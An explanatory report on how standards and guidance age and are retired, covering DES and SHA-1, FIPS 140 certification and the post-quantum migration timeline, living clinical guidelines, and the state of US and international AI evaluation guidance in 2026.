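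The National Bureau of Standards, and then its successor NIST, reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993 because banks and agencies had built it into their equipment and there was no approved replacement for general use. In 1993 NIST said it would consider stronger alternatives at the 1998 review, and in January 1997 it began an open competition for a new cipher.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. In October 1999 NIST reaffirmed DES for the fourth time, but preferred Triple DES and allowed DES on its own only in older systems. NIST published the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in November 2001 and withdrew DES in May 2005. A transition plan gave agencies two more years to stop using DES.

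NIST took 58 months from the start of the competition to publish the AES standard. Because it started 18 months before the machine that broke DES appeared, agencies waited 40 months for a replacement after the break. If NIST had started only after the break and worked at the same speed, the standard would have come out in 2003. The five-year reviews required a decision about DES, but they did little by themselves because the reviewers kept making the same decision without a replacement available.

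### SHA-1, 1995 to 2030

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Signing software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file, which is safe only if nobody can produce a *collision*, two different files with the same fingerprint. SHA-1, which NIST adopted in April 1995, was for years the usual hash function for digital signatures. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that collisions were easier to find than SHA-1's designers had intended, though producing one still took too much computation to be practical. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced one in February 2017.

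This time NIST already had a replacement, the SHA-2 family, which it had published in 2002. In 2006 it told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as they could, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. In 2011 it extended the deadline, deprecating SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013 and disallowing new ones after that. The ban still took effect 38 months before the first SHA-1 collision was announced in 2017. The web was slower, and Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities only weeks before that announcement.

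NIST let agencies keep using SHA-1 for purposes that don't depend on collisions being hard to find. In December 2022 it announced that they should stop using SHA-1 altogether by December 31, 2030.

| | DES | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | January 1977 | April 1995 |
| Published warning | June 1977 | February 2005 |
| Practical break | July 1998 | February 2017 |
| Replacement standard | November 2001 | August 2002 |
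| Withdrawal or final date | May 2005 | December 2030 |
| Warning to break | 21 years | 12 years |
| Break to final date | 6 years 10 months | 13 years 10 months |
| Warning to final date | 28 years | 25 years 10 months |

The gap between the break and the final retirement date is about twice as long for SHA-1 as for DES, but NIST handled SHA-1 better because it banned the dangerous use before anyone could exploit it. The 2030 date applies to the remaining uses.

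### Certified modules and the September 2026 cut-off

Federal agencies must also buy encryption products that an accredited laboratory has tested. A standard called FIPS 140 sets the rules for these tests, and the software or hardware under test is called a *cryptographic module*. FIPS 140-2 came out in 2001, and the next edition, FIPS 140-3, came out in March 2019. NIST began validating modules against FIPS 140-3 on September 22, 2020, according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page that the agency still updates.

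FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 overlapped for six years. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to "historical" status on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026). Agencies should no longer include historical modules in new purchases, but may keep them in existing systems if they accept the risk. Vendors spent the summer before the cut-off queuing for new certificates, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026). Each new certificate also has an end date, and the one for the Go programming language's encryption library runs until November 12, 2031.

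A certificate covers one exact version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a fault may have to get the corrected version validated. New algorithms also have to wait for certification. NIST published its first standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, in August 2024. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the widely used OpenSSL library included two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, 8 months later, in April 2025, but received its certificate only after another 19 months, in November 2026. Vendors who build OpenSSL into their products still have to package and test the certified version.

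By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst collected (under 3 percent) covered either algorithm. An agency can therefore face a migration deadline without having a product it is allowed to use. Adoption has been much faster outside regulated systems, where nobody has to wait for a certificate. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that post-quantum encryption protected 73 percent of the human traffic on its network, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* (2026).

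### Planned dates for RSA and elliptic curves

The new algorithms will replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign documents. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody is known to have built one, but attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if one is built.

NIST (2024) released the initial public draft of its retirement schedule on November 12, 2024. In a reply to the announcement, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein wrote that he had hoped for a much faster timeline for elliptic curves. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out on October 27, 2026, more than 21 months after comments closed in January 2025.

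NIST kept the main dates from its draft and still plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The draft applied the 2030 date only to weaker key sizes, according to a copy of its signature table from NAESB, an energy industry standards body. Stronger keys would have stayed acceptable until they were disallowed in 2035. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) describes no such exception in the final report. It also lists EdDSA, a signature method that had only a 2035 date in the draft, among those that NIST will deprecate after 2030.

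The White House set earlier deadlines for sensitive federal systems in June 2026.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial products for national security systems must support post-quantum algorithms |
| January 2, 2030 | Federal agencies must support TLS 1.3 |
| December 31, 2030 | Priority federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
| December 31, 2031 | Priority federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
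| After 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves |

The 2027 rule comes from a separate policy for national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. For civilian agencies, OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) aims to remove as much of the quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* notes that a 2022 memorandum used similar wording with a date of 2035.

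NIST says that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. Counting from August 2024, full use would come between 2034 and 2044, so agencies would have to move about as fast as they ever have to meet the 2035 date. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 24 large agencies it examined had fully carried out its three preparatory steps: listing vulnerable systems, estimating costs and testing the new algorithms (MeriTalk, *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*).

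### Weaknesses found with AI

NIST based this schedule on forecasts about quantum computers, but in 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses unrelated to those forecasts. In July, researchers using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a lesser one in a cut-down version of AES. Neither affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

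Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought that AI had become good at this work at the best possible time, because cryptographers were still choosing among new methods. His optimism depended on AI not undermining all the hard mathematical problems that they rely on. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can confirm a complete break by running the code, but experts may have to examine a subtler result closely. A computer-checked proof helps only if somebody has checked that the theorem is the right one. Standards bodies will need people to do this checking, and discoveries could arrive faster than those people can assess them.

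On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the replacement standards NIST wants everyone to adopt. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the new method in the papers falls far short of breaking either standard. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the method would need far more computing power at the sizes NIST specifies than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical.

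On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US systems, told the owners of those systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA and two other agencies also said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. The NSA also advised moving to TLS 1.3 and isolating and monitoring systems that can't be upgraded, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

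NIST followed on December 3. It reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised to retire the old algorithms faster, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. NIST had issued its final schedule 37 days earlier.

Some of the reasons emerged on December 5, when OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. The companies said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the details and won't publish their methods. They also moved up the migration of their own systems, which had been several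 years away, to the first half of 2027. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies argued against slowing legitimate research and announced no suspension.

The companies and the agencies haven't named the affected algorithms, so others have had to guess. Several cryptographers pointed to P-256, an elliptic curve that the NSA dropped from its recommendations in 2015. On December 4, Google said Chrome would show a full-page warning after March 15 on sites whose certificates depend on P-256. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). Website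 owners had 14 weeks' notice, while NIST's published schedule still allowed the curve until the end of 2035. Mozilla is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date.

### What a date announced in advance can do

Announcing a retirement date early gives people time to prepare, which matters most for equipment that is hard to change. Some devices can't update the code that checks software signatures once they leave the factory. If a manufacturer sells such a device in 2027 and expects it to last 15 years, the device needs post-quantum signatures from the start, because NIST will disallow the older signature algorithms eight years into its life. Buyers can also cite the date in contract negotiations, and agencies can cite it in funding requests.

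The date is also a public commitment, though NIST has moved one before, as it did with SHA-1 signatures. A distant date can do harm as well if people read it as a promise that the algorithm will be safe until then. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, explained the danger with an inequality. Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the years that migration will take, and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. The data is at risk if

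x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 25 years (x) and will finish migrating to new encryption in four years (y), at the end of 2030. Then x + y is 29, and the last records sent under the old encryption are safe only if nobody can break it before the end of 2055. A deadline can shorten y, but nobody knows z, the number of years until someone can break the old encryption, and the 2026 discoveries show that z can shrink without any progress in quantum computing.

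NIST can prepare for surprises by approving replacements before anyone needs them. Its post-quantum signature method SLH-DSA rests on different mathematics from ML-DSA, so agencies would have an alternative if ML-DSA failed. Organisations can also use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one and is designed to stay secure as long as either remains unbroken. NIST accepts hybrids but regards them as temporary because they add cost and complexity. In 2024, Bernstein asked for a clear statement that the elliptic-curve deadlines would not rule out hybrids.

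A more general preparation is *crypto agility* (NIST, 2025), the ability to replace an algorithm without disrupting the systems that use it. Agility would shorten the technical part of the adoption lag, but federal buyers would still need certified products. If NIST had to retire ML-KEM suddenly, an agency with well-designed software might switch algorithms in a day, then find that no certified module included the replacement. At the pace of OpenSSL's last validation, the agency would wait 19 months for one.

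## Clinical guidelines and how long they stay valid

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations to doctors on how to diagnose or treat a condition. A panel of clinicians, researchers and often patients writes it after reviewing the published studies. A guideline usually goes out of date one recommendation at a time, as new trials come out, whereas an encryption algorithm can fail within days. Researchers have measured how fast guidelines go out of date, and some publishers now update each recommendation separately instead of waiting for the next edition.

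### Measuring shelf life

The measurements use survival analysis, which Blind also applied to technology standards, to estimate what share of a group of guidelines is still valid after a given time.

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues assessed 17 guidelines that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) still had in circulation. They surveyed 170 members of the original panels, 71 percent of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. They counted a guideline as out of date if the new evidence and the experts' judgement called for an update. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team couldn't reach a conclusion on the last. About half the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years and one in ten after 3.6 years,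 so the team advised checking guidelines every three years. AHRQ (2002) published the resulting advice to withdraw almost half of the guidelines, add information to six and leave three in circulation.

Guidelines rely on *systematic reviews*, which search for every study on a question and often pool the results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published from 1995 to 2005. A review counted as out of date if new studies changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed the size of the effect by at least half, or would change a doctor's decision, for example by revealing a new harm. By this definition, 57 of the reviews went out of date. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23 were out of date within two years and 7 were already out of date when they were published.

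A review can already be out of date when it is published because drafting takes time. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of eight months between the last literature search and publication. The longest gap was almost four years. A panel that bases its guideline on a published review adds its own drafting time to that delay.

In 2014 a Spanish-led team published a survival analysis of individual recommendations. They picked 113 at random from four Spanish guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, and searched for newer trials and reviews. They counted a recommendation as out of date from the publication of the first "key" study, one that could trigger an update. The results depend heavily on judgement, because the clinical experts and the methodologist agreed poorly on which studies were key.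 New studies reversed the direction of only one recommendation, on drugs for depression.

| What the researchers followed | What counted as out of date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 US guidelines | New evidence and experts' judgement called for an update | Half after 5.8 years |
| 100 systematic reviews | New studies changed a main result or would change a doctor's decision | Half after 5.5 years |
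| 113 Spanish recommendations | One new study could trigger an update | 8 percent after 1 year, 14 after 2, 19 after 3 and 22 after 4 |

### When is a whole guideline out of date?

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* discusses how many of a heart failure guideline's 37 recommendations would have to be invalid before the whole text needed an update. If its recommendations aged as fast as the Spanish ones, about seven would be out of date after three years. Rewriting the whole guideline at that point would mean redoing 30 recommendations that were still sound, but waiting until most were invalid would leave doctors with bad advice for many years.

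Fixed review dates don't solve this. *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) noted that a scheduled review wastes money if the field has hardly changed and comes too late if the field changes quickly. ISO's new stability dates address the same problem.

Frequent checks keep more of the text valid. Based on the Spanish figures, if a publisher updated every outdated recommendation once every four years, an average of 13 percent of its recommendations would be out of date at any time. With yearly updates, the average would be 4 percent. But the Spanish team's single check of four guidelines took 43 people almost 1,200 hours. They went through more than 39,000 references to find 69 key studies for the sampled recommendations.

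### How a living guideline works

A *living guideline* is one whose publisher keeps searching for new evidence and revises individual recommendations when the evidence warrants it. Many living guidelines come out in numbered versions, so unlike the HTML standard, they aren't living documents in the strict sense.

The publisher first decides which questions warrant a living guideline. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* gives three criteria: the topic matters for health decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new studies are likely to change the conclusions. The publisher also needs enough staff to do the searches.

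It then searches at regular intervals. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) searched weekly for its COVID-19 guidelines and checked ongoing trials every month, so it often knew which results were coming. According to *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, some COVID-19 teams searched daily at the height of the pandemic, while the team behind Australia's stroke guidelines searches every three months.

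Most search results don't change the guidance, so the publisher needs a rule for when to act. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) lists NICE's triggers, which include a relevant study that could affect a recommendation, a change in policy or law, a drug's withdrawal or a serious safety warning, and data showing that the disease has changed.

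When a trigger occurs, the team revises only the affected recommendation. At Australia's Stroke Foundation, a small group of clinical experts and stroke survivors agrees on the change, and a steering group checks it. The foundation then publishes the change online and emails registered users.

NICE's system was fast, with updates coming out an average of 29 days after the trigger, according to McFarlane and colleagues. They also ran a survival analysis of 1,182 recommendations in 26 COVID-19 guidelines and found a median life of 739 days, compared with about five years for ordinary NICE guidelines. Drug recommendations lasted a median of 335 days, while recommendations on other treatments, such as breathing support, lasted 775.

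These lifetimes measure something different from those in the earlier studies, because NICE counted withdrawals and small edits as well as changes in evidence. Over half of the recommendations dealt with how to organise services, and NICE withdrew many of these, probably because hospitals no longer needed emergency arrangements. A team that checks every week will also find reasons to edit that a five-yearly review would miss.

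### Fourteen versions in 38 months

The World Health Organization (WHO) published the first version of its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs on September 2, 2020, and the fourteenth on November 10, 2023. That is an average of one version every 90 days.

The guideline's second version covered the antiviral remdesivir. WHO's large Solidarity trial released its results on October 15, 2020, and 36 days later the panel advised against the drug, whatever the severity of the illness. Other changes took longer. In July 2021, the panel recommended IL-6 receptor blockers, a class of drugs that calm the immune system, almost five months after the British RECOVERY trial first reported that one of them saved lives.

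The panel later reversed part of its advice on remdesivir. In April 2022, after further trials, it suggested the drug for patients who weren't yet severely ill but were at the highest risk of hospital admission. By the fourteenth version, the single recommendation of 2020 had become five, one each for patients at high, moderate and low risk and for those with severe and critical illness. A doctor who remembered only WHO's 2020 advice against remdesivir would have been wrong about two of these groups.

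The advice on sotrovimab, an antibody treatment, changed because the virus mutated. In January 2022 the panel suggested the drug for high-risk patients, and eight months later strongly recommended against it. The trials that supported it had been sound, but laboratory tests showed that the antibody no longer neutralised the new variants well. Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, explain that the panel accepted laboratory tests as enough to rule out a benefit, but still required clinical trials to show that an antibody works. The panel could therefore withdraw advice faster than it could give it, which is sensible when a drug is scarce and others are available.

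Some recommendations changed because the panel had reconsidered what patients would want. It originally assumed that patients would consider a treatment worthwhile if it cut their risk of going to hospital by six percentage points. In 2023 it lowered this threshold to 1.5 points because the disease had become milder and the drugs more familiar and easier to get. The panel then suggested the antiviral combination nirmatrelvir/ritonavir for patients whose initial risk was 3 percent, which no drug could have cut by six points.

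Each recommendation in the guideline has its own date. For example, the advice to give corticosteroids to severely ill patients is marked with its original date of September 2020 and a note that the fourteenth version didn't change it. The Pentagon's lists of policy documents give readers much less information, since they date only each document as a whole and its latest change.

The guideline is harder to cite because *The BMJ* published all fourteen versions under the same reference, with the year 2020, so a citation in the usual form doesn't show which version is meant. In the fifth version, Rochwerg and colleagues (2021) asked readers to add the update number and the date of access. The fourteenth version was the last in the journal. WHO published the next one, *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025), on its own website, which also lists the earlier versions by number and date.

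### The work of keeping a guideline alive

*Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people involved in Australia's living stroke guidelines, which contain more than 300 recommendations. Of the 41 developers who answered the question on workload, 23 said it had gone up. Four said it had gone down, because each update was smaller. Developers found the work hard to predict and worried about long-term funding.

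About two-thirds of the users who responded trusted the living version more than the old one and were more likely to follow it. But only 178 of the 18,240 people on the mailing list responded, and they were probably among the most interested.

More frequent updates are harder to sustain. Australia's COVID-19 taskforce promised weekly updates, and contributors quoted in *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* called the pace "superb", "relentless" and "onerous". Some asked whether every panel needed to meet weekly when few new studies were coming out. In *Towards a new model for producing evidence-based guidelines*, developers of ordinary guidelines said they hesitated to ask for more help from experts who were already "extraordinarily fatigued" by the last edition. One feared that continuous updating "gets triggered when somebody's favourite paper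 gets published". Agreeing in advance on a rule for when to update reduces that risk, although the Spanish study suggests that experts will still disagree about which papers meet it.

Readers also have to keep up with changes to guidelines. NICE updated or withdrew 954 COVID-19 recommendations in 30 months, an average of about seven a week. No doctor would have needed all of them, but a hospital that had based local procedures on several of the guidelines would have had to check each change to them.

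*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on recommendations that later guidelines had changed. The models received the old recommendation and the new evidence in one condition, only the old recommendation in another, and only the clinical topic in a third. The first condition matters most because it tests whether supplying the new evidence is enough to correct outdated answers.

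### Leaving living mode

A publisher can't monitor every clinical question indefinitely. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting standard, tells authors to state in advance whether and how they will stop updating a review. It mentions four possible reasons for stopping: the evidence has become conclusive, the topic matters less, no new studies are expected, or funding has run out.

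The American College of Physicians used a similar test in February 2026, when it published the third version of its advice on antiviral treatment, *Outpatient Treatment of Confirmed COVID-19 in Symptomatic Adults* (Qaseem, Obley and colleagues, 2026). It retired the topic from living status because neither this update nor earlier checks had led to important changes. The college also issues numbered alerts between versions. Its living guideline on depression was still at version 1 when it received its fourth alert in March 2026, according to the college.

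WHO kept its COVID-19 drug guideline in living mode but updated it less often. After 13 updates in 38 months, the next took 21 months. When a guideline is formally retired, readers know that nobody is checking for new evidence any more. When a living guideline isn't updated, they can't tell whether its publisher has found nothing new or has stopped looking, unless the publisher also gives the date of its last search.

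Single recommendations can also move in and out of living mode, in which they are updated continuously. Taking a settled one out frees staff to monitor another. *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* describes how a panel voted on which parts of a guideline on a lung infection in infants should move to living mode. After two rounds, the panel still hadn't agreed on seven recommendations.

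### Searching and screening with AI

Much of the work in updating a guideline is reading thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few relevant studies. *Recall*, the share of relevant studies that a method finds, matters most because a missed trial could have changed the recommendation.

| Test | Models | Share of relevant studies found | Reduction in screening work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living review on loss of pleasure, with two updates | GPT-4o | 100 percent of studies in the final review | 65 to 85 percent |
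| Five reviews on treatments and costs | Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 to 100 percent | 62 to 97 percent |
| The same five reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 77 to 89 percent | 76 to 99 percent |
| A review on emergency department overcrowding | LLaMA 3.3 and LLaMA 4 Scout | 67.5 and 80 percent | Not measured |

The first row comes from *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, which refined its prompts on 1,045 records before testing them on almost 12,000 more. The next two rows come from *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*. The last comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, which concluded that neither model should exclude studies on its own. Results vary widely between reviews, so a team would have to test a model on its own topic first.

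According to *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, most published studies of AI screening evaluated models that newer ones have overtaken. The test of Llama 3.1 in the table, for example, came out two years after Meta released the model in July 2024. Current models probably do better, but a guideline body that waits for published evidence about them will always be choosing among older models.

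Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, went further and used AI for almost the whole process, from framing the question to drafting the recommendation. In their system, two AI agents work in parallel on tasks such as screening studies and extracting data, and a human expert settles any disagreements. They used it to update a 2017 NICE recommendation against lenses that give cataract patients both near and distance vision, while a separate group updated it by hand.

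| | With AI | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 27 | 25 |
| Time from start to draft | 192 minutes, including 65 of expert time | 23 days |
| Draft recommendation | Consider the lenses | Consider the lenses |
| Average rating by 15 outside experts, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.87 |

The same experts, who didn't know where each text came from, gave the 2017 recommendation 1.53. The comparison covers only one question, and 15 raters are too few to show that the two new versions are equally good. Part of the time saved came from replacing a committee. The manual group's eight members took three days to agree on a recommendation, while the AI version came from two specialists and a panel of simulated doctors, officials and patients. A guideline body would still need a committee to take responsibility for the advice.

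In tests on 12 older NICE questions, Lin and colleagues' system found 89 percent of the relevant studies with expert help and 80 percent without it. On their own, the agents judged that a trial had properly concealed its random assignment because the report contained the word "sealed", although the report lacked the other details an expert would look for. If both agents overlooked the same number in a paper, they didn't disagree, so the system didn't alert anyone. In 20 further tests from other branches of medicine, the system omitted 19 percent of the data it should have extracted.

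Few living guidelines have adopted AI so far. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, Ismaila, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to March 2026 and found only three studies that described AI or automation in living guidelines, none of which covered the whole process. If tools like GUIDE spread, searching and data extraction will take up a smaller share of the time between updates, and panel meetings a larger one.

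### What other fields can copy

Other publishers could also update individual recommendations instead of the whole book. They would have to divide the text into parts that make sense separately, date each part, and decide in advance what evidence would prompt a review. This is easier for a list of treatments than for a design standard, where a new requirement in one clause may conflict with another. But treatment recommendations can also depend on each other. WHO had recommended IL-6 receptor blockers and baricitinib as alternatives. When RECOVERY found that patients benefited from taking both, the WHO panel had to change both recommendations in September 2022.

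Medicine also has advantages that many fields lack. Researchers register trials before they run them, so a guideline team can know which results to expect. Trials of the same disease often measure the same outcomes, such as deaths, so the team can pool a new result with the old ones and see whether the answer has changed. In a field without trials, a publisher would need some other measurable trigger for an update, such as most models scoring close to the maximum on an AI benchmark.

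Of the 1,182 recommendations that McFarlane and colleagues studied, 1,074 rested on the committee's consensus and cited no studies. These lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 for those based on quantitative studies. Consensus advice may really stay valid for longer, but it is also harder to prove wrong, because no particular result would contradict it.

Doctors can usually act on a new drug recommendation with their next patient, but a factory that has to replace its equipment to comply can't follow a standard that changes every 90 days, however good the evidence.

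## Government guidance on testing AI models

An AI *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Guidance on evaluations goes out of date quickly because companies replace their leading models every few months. By mid-November 2026, according to *AI #195* by the newsletter writer Zvi, Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2. Most of the US government's guidance on testing such models is still in draft. The European Union has put duties into law, but the technical standards for part of that law are late. AI companies revise their own safety rules faster because they don't need anyone else to agree.

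### NIST's drafts, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 NIST began writing *zero drafts*, early texts of possible standards that it gives to the private-sector committees that normally write standards. Its outline for one of these, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), is general because NIST thought the field was moving too fast for a technical standard. The standard would define terms such as "testing" and "evaluation" and help organisations turn their aims into requirements they can check. NIST treats testing as only one kind of evaluation, which includes scoring a model on a fixed set of questions but not interviewing staff about which of two chatbots suits them.

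NIST put specific methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. The appendix separates this fast-changing material from the rest of the document only in layout. An appendix to an ISO/IEC standard belongs to the same edition as the main text, so a committee can update it only through an amendment or a new edition.

NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document either. It will submit the draft to the US committee that works with ISO and IEC on AI, after which it will have no more influence than a typical contributor. NIST took comments on the outline until September 12, 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. At the end of May 2026, a task group in NIST's AI consortium still had the job of developing the draft, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. If the international committee accepted a proposal in January 2027 and used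 all the time that ISO and IEC allow, the standard would come out in mid-2030, about five years after the outline.

NIST's next document was more specific. On January 30, 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers how to choose and run automatically scored benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. CAISI expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version in the eight months since. The leading models when the draft came out included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their makers have since replaced all three.

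NIST AI 800-3, published on February 19, 2026, should age more slowly because it deals with statistics. Suppose a model answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its *benchmark accuracy*, the score on those questions, is exactly 80 percent. Its *generalised accuracy*, the score it would get across all questions of that kind, is less certain, because a different 200 questions might have been harder. The standard error is

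√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, so the generalised accuracy probably lies within about 5.5 points of 80 percent. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on the wider range of questions it represents.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compares ways of estimating these figures, using 22 models and three benchmarks. One method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its scores were similar to those from simpler methods and had narrower margins of error, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. On one benchmark, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to which questions were hard for the models. The 22 models will soon be obsolete, but the distinction between the two kinds of accuracy doesn't depend on them.

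On August 7 NIST released a draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing assessments of any AI system. It is broader than AI 800-2 but leaves each organisation to choose its own tests. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST asked reviewers to comment on its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which the 2025 outline was supposed to settle.

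The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was released on November 24. It is about *uplift*, the extent to which AI helps people do a task better than they could without it. Reviewers have until February 22, 2027, to comment. By then, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 will be about three months old.

| Document | Date | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
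|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a testing standard | 2025 | Terms and general approach | Not yet submitted as a standard, as far as is known |
| AI 800-2 | January 30, 2026 | Automated benchmarks | Draft, comments closed March 31 |
| AI 800-3 | February 19, 2026 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| AI 200-2 | August 7, 2026 | Designing an assessment | Draft, comments closed October 6 |
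| SP 2400-801 | November 24, 2026 | Uplift | Draft, open for comments |

Readers can't tell from a document's number whether it is final. AI 800-3 is finished, while AI 800-2 is still a draft. Anyone following only the AI 800 series would also miss the uplift draft, which is numbered in a different series.

The names have changed as well. "SI" in the title of the uplift draft stands for "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The order kept the government's existing definition of AI and barred agencies from publicly acknowledging the change, according to *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, a Space.com report about NASA. The NIST centre that writes the testing guidance was the U.S. AI Safety Institute in January 2025, CAISI a year later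 and CAISSI by October 2026. Without a statement of supersession, readers have to work out for themselves that the new name replaces the old one.

### International guidance that cites a draft

Nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, work with the EU on AI testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. On July 23, 2026, the network announced its first guidance, written for independent organisations that test other people's models. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2.

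*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers to "NIST AI 800-2" about ten times in its main text without mentioning that it is a draft. The links lead to the initial public draft, but only the bibliography identifies it as one. The name is an undated reference and the links are dated ones, so they will point to different texts once NIST publishes a final version.

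Some of the network's sentences could then become wrong. For example, it says that NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls *capability elicitation*, which means finding the prompts and settings that bring out a model's full ability. NIST asked reviewers to suggest glossary terms and point out unclear content, so it may well change some of its terms.

The IETF is stricter. Its Internet-Drafts expire after six months and may be cited only as work in progress. An Internet-Draft posted on the same day as AI 800-2 would have expired a week after the network's announcement. NIST's drafts have no expiry date, but each has its own identifier. The second public draft of an earlier document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is "AI 800-1 2pd".

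In a hypothetical example, a testing company evaluates a bank's chatbot in August 2026 and reports that it "followed NIST AI 800-2". NIST then publishes the final version in March 2027, with different advice on prompts. An auditor who opens the final version in 2028 will think the company ignored its advice on prompts. If the company had cited "NIST AI 800-2, initial public draft, January 2026", the auditor would know which text to check.

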